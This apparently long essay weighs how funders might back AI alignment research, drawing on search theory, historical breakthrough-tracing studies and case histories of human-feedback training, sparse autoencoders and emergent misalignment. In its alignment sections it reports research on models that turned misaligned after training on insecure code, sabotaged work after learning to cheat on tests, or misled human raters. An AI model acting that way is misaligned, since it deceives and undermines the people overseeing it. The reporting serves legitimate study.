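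Weitzman's rule assigns each box a reservation price, the guaranteed sum at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping with that sum and opening the box. This is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. She opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Theatttractiveness of a box does not depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, because she can fall back on something else, but a wider spread of good outcomes moves it earlier in the order. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, uses a similar pair of boxes to explain why the riskier one should be opened first. A searcher who opened the safer box first would open the riskier one next whatever she had found, so the first result would not help her decide what to do.

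Whether this favors funding moonshots first depends on the size of the reward. If a project costs c and has a chance p of a reward R, and otherwise yields nothing, its reservation price without discounting is R − c/p. Among projects that pursue the same reward, Pandora should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A long shot with a lower chance per dollar should go first only if its reward is large enough to make up the difference. Some alignment projects may meet this condition, since a method that worked on systems far beyond human ability would be worth more than one that worked only on this year's models. But omega's advantage in the example is less than 1%, so a small error in the estimates would reverse the order.

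Weitzman warned that his rule does not easily generalise. He had left out parallel search, correlated projects, the option to abandon a project halfway and a binding time limit, and alignment funders have to deal with all of these. Others have relaxed some of his assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices still work for many kinds of searcher who learn about the remaining boxes as they go. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, let the searcher take a box without looking inside, and found that this can change the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop. An AI company does something similar when it relies on a safety method that nobody has tested on a system as capable as its newest one.

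### How researchers divide themselves

Researchers also choose approaches for themselves, and funding affects their choices. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do best when some of its members work on an approach that everyone considers inferior. Suppose 20 researchers can choose between two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of being workable, and method B has an independent 30% chance. If a method is workable, each researcher on it has a 20% chance of making it succeed. With all 20 on method A, the chance of a success is 59%. With 13 on A and 7 on B, it is 67%. The last few people on A add very little, because if the method is workable, someone else will probably make it succeed anyway.

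Researchers who cared only about working on the more promising method would all choose A. Kitcher claimed that ambition can spread them out, because a crowded method becomes less attractive if everyone on a successful method shares the credit equally. In this example, researchers stop switching when 15 are on A and 5 are on B, which gives a 66% chance of success. This is close to the best division, though A still has slightly too many researchers, as Dasgupta and Maskin would expect.

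This works only if researchers roughly agree on each method's odds of success and care about credit for success. A dominant funder can easily undo it. If Coefficient Giving favours one method and pays people to work on it whether or not it succeeds, researchers have less reason to avoid crowded methods. How researchers are spread across methods then depends heavily on Coefficient's estimate of the odds.

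Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how communication affects the way scientists divide their effort in papers published in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. They can't tell immediately which treatment is better, whereas the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw example can see at once whether a piece fits. If all the scientists hear each other's results, a run of bad luck with the better treatment can lead the whole community to drop it, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learned more slowly but more often settled on the better treatment.

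In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the two options are close in quality and data are scarce. Alignment research may meet this condition, since the field is small and its results are often noisy. A funder could respond by continuing to support a few unfashionable projects despite poor early results, instead of restricting communication. But a less connected community takes longer to reach its better answer, which is useful only if it arrives in time.

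### Paying people to explore

The economist Gustavo Manso showed in 2011 how the terms of payment affect whether people try new methods. Suppose a researcher has two grants in a row. An accepted method succeeds 60% of the time. A new method has a 45% chance of being right, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. If she tries the new method first and returns to the accepted one after a failure, she can expect 1.23 successes over the two grants, compared with 1.20 if she uses the accepted method throughout. But if a failed first grant ends her funding, the accepted method is the better choice, because she can expect 0.96 successes with it and 0.90 with the new one.

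A funder can change the researcher's choice by paying only for success on the second grant. She then has a 78% chance of being paid if she explores first and a 60% chance if she doesn't. Manso showed more generally that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, and sometimes rewards it, while paying well for later success. An inducement prize rewards later success, but the researcher bears the cost of early failures.

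Funders often do the opposite. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes research which found that the US National Institutes of Health renewed its most common grant less often when first-stage results were riskier. It also describes a comparison of biomedical scientists that fits Manso's theory, though the result may instead reflect which scientists the more patient funder picked.

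Manso's contract requires the funder to recognise success and to keep a promise made years earlier. Alignment funders may struggle with both. Coefficient's typical project grant is too short to reward late success unless renewal is likely, and OpenAI's fellowship is shorter still. If the funder measures success by a benchmark score, researchers will explore ways to raise the score. A researcher who made no effort also fails early, so the funder needs a way to tell her from one whose good idea didn't work.

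### What a deadline changes

Scherer reworked Nelson's aircraft example so that up to three prototypes were built one at a time, stopping at the first good design. The expected cost fell to $80.4 million, less than for any number of parallel prototypes, but the expected time rose to 65.7 months. A funder with a deadline may not be able to wait that long.

Suppose an alignment project takes two years to produce a result that anyone can judge, and the deadline is four years away. The funder makes its first grants now and uses their results in year two to choose the next ones. The results of those grants arrive in year four, in time to choose which method to use but too late to fund anything else. The funder has one chance to redirect its funding. If results take three years instead, a project started after the first ones arrive will not be ready to judge by the deadline.

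Scherer's calculations indicate roughly how broad the first round should be. In one example, each experiment costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. The experiments in each round run in parallel, and the funder stops after the first round with a success.

| Rounds available | Experiments in each round | Chance of success by the end |
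|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% |
| 2 | 87 | 83% |
| 3 | 74 | 89% |
| 4 | 66 | 93% |

A funder with fewer rounds should start more experiments in the first. Scherer also found that most of the extra profit from working in stages comes with the second round, so two rounds are much better than one. These figures assume that a failed experiment gives no information about the remaining ones. If it does, waiting for results is more valuable, and a deadline that prevents waiting does more harm.

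A time limit can also make Weitzman's order the wrong one. Omega takes two periods, so if the firm had only two periods and could develop one technology at a time, it couldn't fall back on alpha if omega failed. Its best plan would be to develop only alpha, which is worth 55.5. If the projects could overlap, the firm should start omega immediately and alpha one period later, so that both finish in time. That plan is worth 57.3.

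For alignment, this means the first round has to cover every direction the funder might want to expand later. A method that needs a two-year pilot followed by a two-year trial on frontier models must start now to be ready in four years. Breadth also has a drawback, because the funder learns almost nothing from a project with too little money or too few people to reach a clear result. It is probably better to pay for adequate tests of several different assumptions than to make many small grants that all rest on the same one.

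### Dividing an AI company's computing power

AI companies face a similar allocation problem with their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company during a takeoff period, the 18 months in which its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. At first the company uses 45% of its computing power for customers, 5% for safety research and 50% for capability research, which makes its models stronger. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

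The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The monthly risk of this rises with AI capability and is multiplied by e⁻ˢ, where S is the stock of safety knowledge, so adding about 0.69 to S makes the risk in every later month half what it would otherwise be. At the starting allocation, half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Doubling that share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

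Gan assumes, rather than estimates, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then tries to reduce this risk without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or delaying any stage of capability by more than 12 months.

If customers give up enough computing power to raise safety's share to 14.8% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%. Moving the extra safety work to the start reduces it to 51.0% for the same loss to customers. The company begins with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through capability development. Knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk, and customers lose less from early cuts because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.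 If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to about 14%.

Capability research could give up computing power instead, but that would delay better models and the point at which the research is finished and its chips can serve customers. Which source involves the smaller loss depends partly on how much the company already spends on research. In Gan's main case, capability research should give up some computing power once its share exceeds about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes free users and some safety work.

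Gan's result on commitment is the most relevant to a funder that can't predict which research will succeed. A regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, and Gan tests its choice in 13 scenarios. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the risk under the chosen split is within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would achieve with another fixed split. The split costs customers the same whether safety research is productive or not, and nearly the same splits are best in either case.

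When safety work also advances capability, the mistake can be much larger, up to 5.9 points in the main case. Capability then arrives sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about this spillover would have put more into safety. Learning in advance whether the spillover exists would eliminate the 5.9-point loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Spillover is a realistic concern in alignment, since training on human feedback made chatbots both more useful and better behaved.

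The risk can be large even when ignorance causes little loss. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the split chosen in the main case leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Gan also treats safety knowledge as a single quantity that grows smoothly with computing power, so the model leaves out failed research directions, shared assumptions and breakthroughs. The model can help funders decide how much computing power safety research should get and when, but not which projects should get it. An outside funder that needs two years to judge a project couldn't judge grants made during an 18-month takeoff until after the takeoff had ended, so it would have to choose its research directions before the takeoff began.

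## Tracing past breakthroughs back to the work and money behind them

Funding models need numbers that nobody has, such as how often projects in a given area succeed. One way to look for them is to trace a known success back to the research behind it and find out who did each piece, who paid for it, and what the researchers wanted at the time. American government agencies did this on a large scale in the 1960s, and others have since traced medicines, highly cited papers and ecological theories. Nobody seems to have done it systematically for alignment, though its best-known results are recent enough for someone to reconstruct their histories.

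### What went into twenty weapons

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined what the US Defense Department had gained from its spending on research. Teams of specialists compared 20 military systems, including missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft, with the equipment each had replaced. They listed what was technically new and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They spent about three months on each system and documented 710 events, all from after the Second World War.

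The teams classified 91% of the events as technology research, such as work on rocket propellants, and the rest as science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected science, which aims at knowledge for its own sake. By contrast, 61% of the events were aimed at a particular military system.

The Defense Department had paid for most of this work. It spent about $10 billion on science and technology between the end of the war and 1963, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. Only 5% of the advances came from the other funders when the teams credited the department with work it had supported indirectly, compared with the 40% or so expected if all research had been equally useful to the military. But the teams were studying the department's own weapons, so research for other purposes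 was likely to contribute less than its share.

In at least three cases, including the Lance missile, development began after someone had wrongly assured the department that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of Lance's events happened after development had started. The planners could set a goal and reach it, but they could not say beforehand which advances they would need, even for an improved version of an existing weapon.

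The researchers behind these advances were mostly conventional, and Kuhn would probably have considered their work ordinary. Nearly half of the advances came from assignments the researchers considered routine. They were also more likely than their peers to stay with the same employer and in the field they had trained in.

Some important scientific contributions came instead from researchers who disagreed strongly with their group about an approach, broke away, and found money elsewhere. In at least four cases the approach became the dominant technology. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funding. This is a warning for alignment, where one funder provides more than half of the outside money.

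Hindsight also found that researchers began work on a typical idea within days of having it. Isenson took this as a reason to give laboratory managers money to spend at their discretion. But the teams traced only ideas that ended up in weapons, so they would have missed an idea that waited two years for a grant and was then forgotten, which may partly explain the speed they found.

### The reply from the National Science Foundation

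These findings threatened the case for public spending on basic research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) commissioned a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memory), and matrix isolation, a way for chemists to trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas. The work behind ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continued, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory until the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

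| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | Improvements in 20 military systems over their predecessors | Five civilian innovations, up to their first introduction |
| Earliest research counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no application in view | 0.3% | About 70% |

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that the NSF's study looked further back than Hindsight did. In the NSF's study, research with no application in view peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 70% of it was more than 20 years old when the innovation appeared. Hindsight's cutoff would have excluded most of that work.

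But the different spans can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the NSF's researchers had ignored everything more than 20 years old. Out of every 100 events, 70 had no application in view, and about 21 of those would remain. The other 30 were mostly more recent, and 19 to 30 of them would remain. Research with no application in view would then make up 41% to 53% of the total, still far above 0.3%.

The rest of the difference probably comes from what the studies traced and how they classified it. A new kind of device is likely to owe more to recent science than the next version of a missile does. The NSF's researchers also had looser categories, so they could count developing a new material as research with no application in view, while the Pentagon's teams might have called it technology. Each agency's findings supported the kind of research it funded.

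Both studies also counted events without weighting them by importance. The transistor, which changed all of electronics, counted as much as a better part for a missile launcher. Isenson acknowledged that basic science was comparatively valuable where it had proved useful. If a few results account for most of the value, as they do among commercial innovations, the share of events that came from basic science is a poor measure of its value.

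Results from basic research on an assigned problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design, while some results from undirected research took 20 years or more. Either delay would be too long for an alignment funder who expects transformative AI within a few years. But software can spread much faster than a new torpedo, so the military figures may be a poor guide to how long an alignment method would take to come into use.

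### Tracing medical advances

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to medicine. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then searched for the research behind them. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on how to judge the benefits of animal research, reports that they found 2,500 publications that had contributed to the advances and attributed 60% of them to basic research. Comroe and Dripps also found that about 40% of the articles they judged essential had no clinical aim. The two figures measure different things, since research on blood clotting can be basic even if the researcher hopes to prevent strokes.

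Supporters of basic research cited these results for decades. Jonathan Grant and colleagues later tried to check them and concluded that the original study was "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". With a revised method, they classed between 2% and 21% of the research behind clinical advances as basic, according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a paper critical of animal experiments. Their study of research cited in clinical guidelines put the figure at 8%. These estimates vary so widely that the share seems to depend heavily on where researchers start tracing and what they count as basic.

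The Pentagon had tested its own method by having two teams trace the same torpedo. One team investigated almost 40% more events, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events, and the two lists had much the same pattern of funders and costs. Different teams can therefore agree when they share definitions and a starting point, though their agreement doesn't show that the definitions are right.

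More recent tracings confirm at least that breakthroughs build on decades of earlier work. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* describes a study that found 433 publications over 46 years behind the cancer drug ipilimumab, and 355 over 47 years behind ivacaftor, a treatment for cystic fibrosis. The study counted only the most influential contributions. No single funder could have planned all that work from the beginning, but many funders could have chosen well at particular points along the way.

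### Papers that slept for decades

In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues studied recognition lags on a much larger scale. They searched more than 22 million articles for "sleeping beauties", papers that receive little attention for years and then a burst of citations. Earlier researchers had picked arbitrary cutoffs for how long a paper must go largely unnoticed to qualify. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient.

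The score compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year. If the paper receives c₀ citations in its first year, cₜ in year t, and its maximum in year m, then

B = Σ [c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)t/m − cₜ] / max(1, cₜ),

where the sum runs from year 0 to year m. A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then receives 50 citations in year 10 scores 225. A paper whose citations rise steadily to the same peak scores zero, and so does one that peaks in the year it appears.

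Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, which suggests that delayed recognition is a matter of degree rather than a rare accident. One of their examples is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned quantum mechanics. By their measure, its citations did not take off until 1994. Many sleeping beauties gained attention after researchers from another discipline found a use for them.

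Citations are an imperfect measure of recognition. Physicists had argued about the Einstein paper for decades before 1994, and a paper can collect citations without changing what anyone does. The score also can't identify work that deserved recognition and never got it, because a paper that nobody ever cites scores zero. Sleeping beauties are evidence that funders would miss some important work if they judged grants by early citations, but funders can't use them to work out which of today's uncited papers to support.

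### What successful ecologists remembered

In *Transformative Research Is Not Easily Predicted* (2017), Gravem, Bachhuber and colleagues asked ecologists about their own influential work. Only four of 72 highly cited ecologists had foreseen at the proposal stage that their work would be transformative. The survey covered 78 researchers in all, according to the University of Basel's *Transformative research is not easily predicted*, so the 72 presumably excludes those who didn't answer this question.

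The paper's example is Robert Paine, who removed starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in the 1960s to see what would happen. Mussels took over and crowded out other species. His work led to the concept of a keystone species, one that holds an ecological community together, which is now relevant well beyond ecology. The paper includes a scoffing remark about the idea that Paine knew he was being transformative "when he started ripping sea stars off rocks".

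Gravem and colleagues concluded that transformative research is inherently unpredictable and that funders should look at a project's goals instead. Oregon State University, where they worked, warned in a statement of harm to incremental research. *Transformative research focus considered harmful*, which cites their paper, warns of the same harm.

But the ecologists' answers can't establish that researchers' early confidence is useless, because the survey left out people whose work never became influential. Four of the 72 ecologists, or 5.6%, recalled thinking their proposals were transformative. That belief would have been a good sign if only 1% of ordinary ecologists had held it, but a bad sign if 20% had, and the survey doesn't show how many did. People also revise their memories, and a famous scientist may say she had no idea because it sounds more modest.

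### The failures that nobody counted

These studies all start from successes and rarely count similar work that led nowhere. Readers can therefore easily mistake the share of successes that came from one kind of research for how often that kind of research succeeds.

Even if most of the papers essential to a breakthrough were basic research, that isn't enough to justify favoring basic research, because funders also need to know how much of each kind was done. Suppose researchers traced a medical advance to 100 essential papers, 60 of them basic and 40 clinical. If the field had published 8,000 basic papers and 2,000 clinical ones in those years, then 0.75% of the basic papers proved essential, compared with 2% of the clinical ones. With those totals reversed, the rates would be 3% and 0.5%. We can't tell from Comroe and Dripps's 60% which case is closer to the truth. Hindsight's finding that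 nearly half of the advances came from routine assignments has the same problem, because routine assignments may have been 30% of the work or 95%.

Isenson acknowledged that "only successes were studied" and that failed projects had no doubt had similar management. He still assumed that other management styles must have worked less well, because fewer useful results had come from them, but he didn't know how often anyone had tried them. Failure is also hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, yet Isenson called it a very productive source of technology that others used.

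Starting from promises gives a very different impression than tracing breakthroughs back. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* summarises a study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues of 101 articles, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors had clearly promised a major new treatment or means of prevention. By 2003, other researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use, and one was in wide use.

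Someone who traced the history of that one treatment would have found a promising basic-science paper behind it, and might have recommended funding more papers like it. The study also included the 100 promising papers that had not led to a similar success. It may understate the success rate, because it followed the papers for only 20 to 24 years and ipilimumab took twice as long to develop from the early research. But many more of the 101 papers would have to succeed later for success to be common.

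Including the failures can also show whether people chose the right projects to continue. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a comparison of 1,026 drugs tested in animals with strokes. The drugs that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. A history of only the successful drugs would have made the choice look better justified. The comparison did not test whether experts can do better when they know that someone is scoring their predictions.

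### How human feedback became standard

Three well-known results in alignment have quite different histories. The oldest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict her choices, and the robot then trained to do what the network predicted she would like. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

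Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already used human approval to train a program to play Tetris in the late 2000s. Christiano and his colleagues made the idea work with modern neural networks, with alignment in mind. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down. Christiano later explained that he had also seen it as a simple first step towards supervising work that people can't evaluate.

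Their employers paid for the research from general budgets. OpenAI was then a non-profit that depended on donations, and Open Philanthropy had awarded it $30 million that spring to support the organisation as a whole. The grant came with an arrangement for Holden Karnofsky to join OpenAI's board. The donor had therefore planned the working conditions and perhaps the direction of the research, but the researchers had chosen the method.

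Other researchers took the paper seriously, but it didn't change how most of them trained their systems. Teams at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarizing text in 2020. Opinion changed in 2022. In March, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November, and the other main developers adopted similar training. The recognition lag was about five years, longer than most project grants last.

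Alignment researchers still argue about whether this advanced their field. Critics say its main effect was to make chatbots good enough to sell, which drew money into AI and left less time to make it safe. Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI was probably small, because companies would have found something similar anyway. He also thought researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study better ones.

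The method also has the weakness shown at the beginning by the example of the rater and her 40,000 lines of code. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check a model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task. In 2026 human feedback remains a standard part of training, alongside feedback from other AI models and automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Human feedback changed developers' methods but did not solve the problem of supervising systems more capable than their overseers.

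### The rise and partial fall of sparse autoencoders

A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model's internal activity hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few entries from a long list of "features". If x is the model's activity, x̂ the reconstruction and f the list of feature strengths, training typically minimises

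‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope each feature will match one concept a person can understand.

The approach has roots in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding, a closely related technique, to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Applying the approach to language models is an example of what Lotfi and colleagues call exaptation, but by 2022 researchers were also choosing it deliberately. That year researchers at Anthropic argued that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and suggested that a sparse code might separate those concepts. A team at Conjecture, a London start-up, reported early experiments that December.

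Enthusiasm grew quickly after that. In autumn 2023 a small group led by Hoagy Cunningham published encouraging results, and Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge came up in almost every conversation with the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published large projects too. The companies paid for these experiments from their research budgets, and outsiders could not have afforded many of them.

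Opinion shifted again in 2025, when researchers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. A team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were not in the training data. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, did better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. In March the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after testing the method on more than 100 datasets.

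In 2026 researchers still use sparse autoencoders, mainly to suggest hypotheses about what a model is doing, but few seem to expect them to produce a complete account of a model's reasoning. *MIT Technology Review* nevertheless put mechanistic interpretability, the wider field, on its list of breakthrough technologies for 2026. A funder who consulted experts in mid-2024 would probably have heard that sparse autoencoders were among the best bets in alignment, but would have heard something quite different from the DeepMind team a year later. Recognition came early here and was partly premature, so a short lag before recognition isn't always good for a funder.

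### An accident with insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result they hadn't been looking for. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them, the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, and some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

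The researchers noticed the odd behaviour while studying whether models can describe habits picked up in training. They then ran controls. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore could not fully explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

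This is close to Kuhn's account of how anomalies arise. The finding also depended on earlier ordinary work, because the team had adapted its examples from an Anthropic study of models with hidden behaviours. Evans's small non-profit, Truthful AI, relies largely on philanthropy. Its funders could not have requested this result, but they had supported a group free enough to drop its original question when it found something stranger.

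By summer, other researchers had reproduced the finding in much smaller models, and OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that controlled the effect, which was a reason to keep using them. In November 2025 Anthropic described a similar effect in a more realistic setting, where a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage other work. *Nature* published a version of the original paper in January 2026. The effect is now well established, but its importance for how companies train their main models is less clear.

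### Whether alignment has had a breakthrough at all

Some researchers would say none of these results is a breakthrough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the field to alchemy, with plenty of activity and no real theory. John Wentworth argued in a 2024 essay that most alignment researchers work on problems they can make progress on and avoid the difficult ones that matter. On this view, a breakthrough would have to give people good reason to trust a system more capable than they are, and nobody has produced one.

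This disagreement is partly about what "breakthrough" means. If changing a field's problems or methods is enough, human feedback qualifies, since it changed both. Sparse autoencoders changed the work of one subfield for about two years, and it is too early to judge emergent misalignment. But a change in methods doesn't by itself help a funder who wants AI to be safe. Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth are right that none of the three results has solved the central problem, and if only a solution counts, there is no alignment breakthrough to trace.

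Breakthroughs don't always come from work with another aim, since human feedback came from people who were trying to do roughly what they did. Useful surprises can also attract notice in less than years, as emergent misalignment did. But a funder can't use these three cases to estimate how often either pattern occurs, because all three are famous, which makes their histories easy to find, and all relied on a handful of companies for models or money.

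Tracing breakthroughs back to their origins leaves out similar work that had less effect. In 2018 Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on the human feedback paper, helped to propose two further methods at OpenAI. One was debate between AI systems, and the other was iterated amplification, which breaks a hard question into parts that a person can judge. Both methods came from largely the same people with the same employer and addressed the central problem more directly than human feedback did, but neither has been nearly as influential. A funder who had judged the proposals by the researchers' records and aims would have had little reason to expect this difference.

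Counting such cases properly would mean repeating what Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did for medicine. Someone would list every alignment method researchers proposed in, say, 2017 and 2018, record who paid for each one and what the researchers promised, and check which methods developers or other researchers were using in 2026. The field was so small in those years that one person could probably do this in a few months.

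## Historical programmes set up to deliver a breakthrough

This section starts with programmes that announced a goal and checks what became of it, so it includes some of the failures that tracing misses. The sample is still skewed towards the largest and most dramatic programmes, because people remember those best. But the five in the table started with very different amounts of knowledge, so they are useful to compare.

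| Programme | Stated goal | Years | Approximate cost | Who chose the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | 1942–45 | $2.2 billion | Committees of scientists, then an army general, Leslie Groves |
| War on Cancer (US) | A cure for cancer | From 1971 | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | The National Cancer Institute, through grants and contracts |
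| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and converse | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion (about $400 million) | A central institute with engineers on loan from companies |
| Strategic Computing (US) | Machine intelligence for three military uses | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Managers at DARPA |
| Human Genome Project (international) | The full sequence of human DNA | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion | Funding agencies, through reviewed grants to centres that followed shared plans |

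The costs are in the money of different years, so they show only rough scale.

### How much physicists knew about the bomb

The physics breakthrough behind the Manhattan Project came before the project, from chemists who were not trying to build anything, though people often cite the project as proof that a government can order a breakthrough. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarding elements with neutrons in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split into two roughly equal parts. Gosling (2010) notes in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, that Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

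The discovery of fission didn't by itself show that a bomb would work. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Only the rare isotope uranium-235 looked suitable, and nobody had enough of it to run the necessary experiments. In May 1941 a scientific review gave no assurance of a bomb before 1945. Two months later a British report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The Americans now had a quantity to aim for, though their own estimate that autumn ranged from two to 100 kilograms.

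The government spent more as the doubts eased. The first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. In December 1941 one team received $400,000 for work on separating the isotopes, and a year later President Roosevelt approved $500 million.

By May 1942 there were four methods for producing bomb material. A committee of scientists couldn't tell which was best, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, much as RAND's economists would later advise. Six months later the project dropped the centrifuge, which many scientists had originally thought the most promising, because parts kept failing in trial runs. The remaining methods were still largely unproven. The gaseous diffusion team had not yet produced any uranium-235, and Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works one day before Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain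 reaction.

Some of these choices look poor in hindsight. The government's uranium committee dismissed a method called thermal diffusion in 1940, but the project built a plant for it in 1944 to feed the other plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of that plant at about $16 million, compared with $512 million for gaseous diffusion and $478 million for electromagnetic separation. The centrifuge later became the world's main way of enriching uranium. The project's choices were good enough to meet a wartime deadline, but few peacetime funders could spend as much.

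The project still met a serious scientific surprise in 1944, when physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would set itself off too early in the bomb they had designed. They had to develop a different design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. It worked in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project also left a network of national laboratories, and its reactors soon supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals and biologists.

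### The wider wartime effort

The atomic bomb project was one of dozens of programmes that began under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran. Others developed radar, methods for mass-producing penicillin, and treatments for malaria. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime model usually cite the Manhattan Project and overlook the OSRD, which managed the broader effort.

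Between 1940 and 1945 the office signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) matched these contracts with patent records to compare patenting across clusters, each defined as one technology in one county. Clusters with and without wartime contracts had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those that had received nothing.

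In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT developed radar, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the Second World War and then fell back, but by 1960 they had climbed to ten times the pre-war level. The firms and inventors who had done the war work don't explain the general pattern, nor do patents that built directly on wartime inventions. Much of the growth came from new firms and from firms that moved in. American invention as a whole also made a lasting shift towards electronics and communications.

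This is some of the best evidence that a funder can choose a direction and change what a country works on. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because a patent may cover a minor improvement. The study also compares places that received directed money with places that received none, so it can't show whether the same sum in open grants would have had as much effect.

### The war on cancer and the hunt for a virus

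In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He wanted the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", according to the government page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. The act he signed that December gave the National Cancer Institute far more money and authority. Willis, a former official at the National Institutes of Health, writes in the essay *Making Our Own Luck* that the act was based on the premise that a cure could come in less than a decade. Yet researchers still disagreed about whether cancer came from viruses or from exposure to outside agents, as *The molecular understanding of cancer* (Pierotti, 2017) notes.

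No cure came within the decade. The US cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

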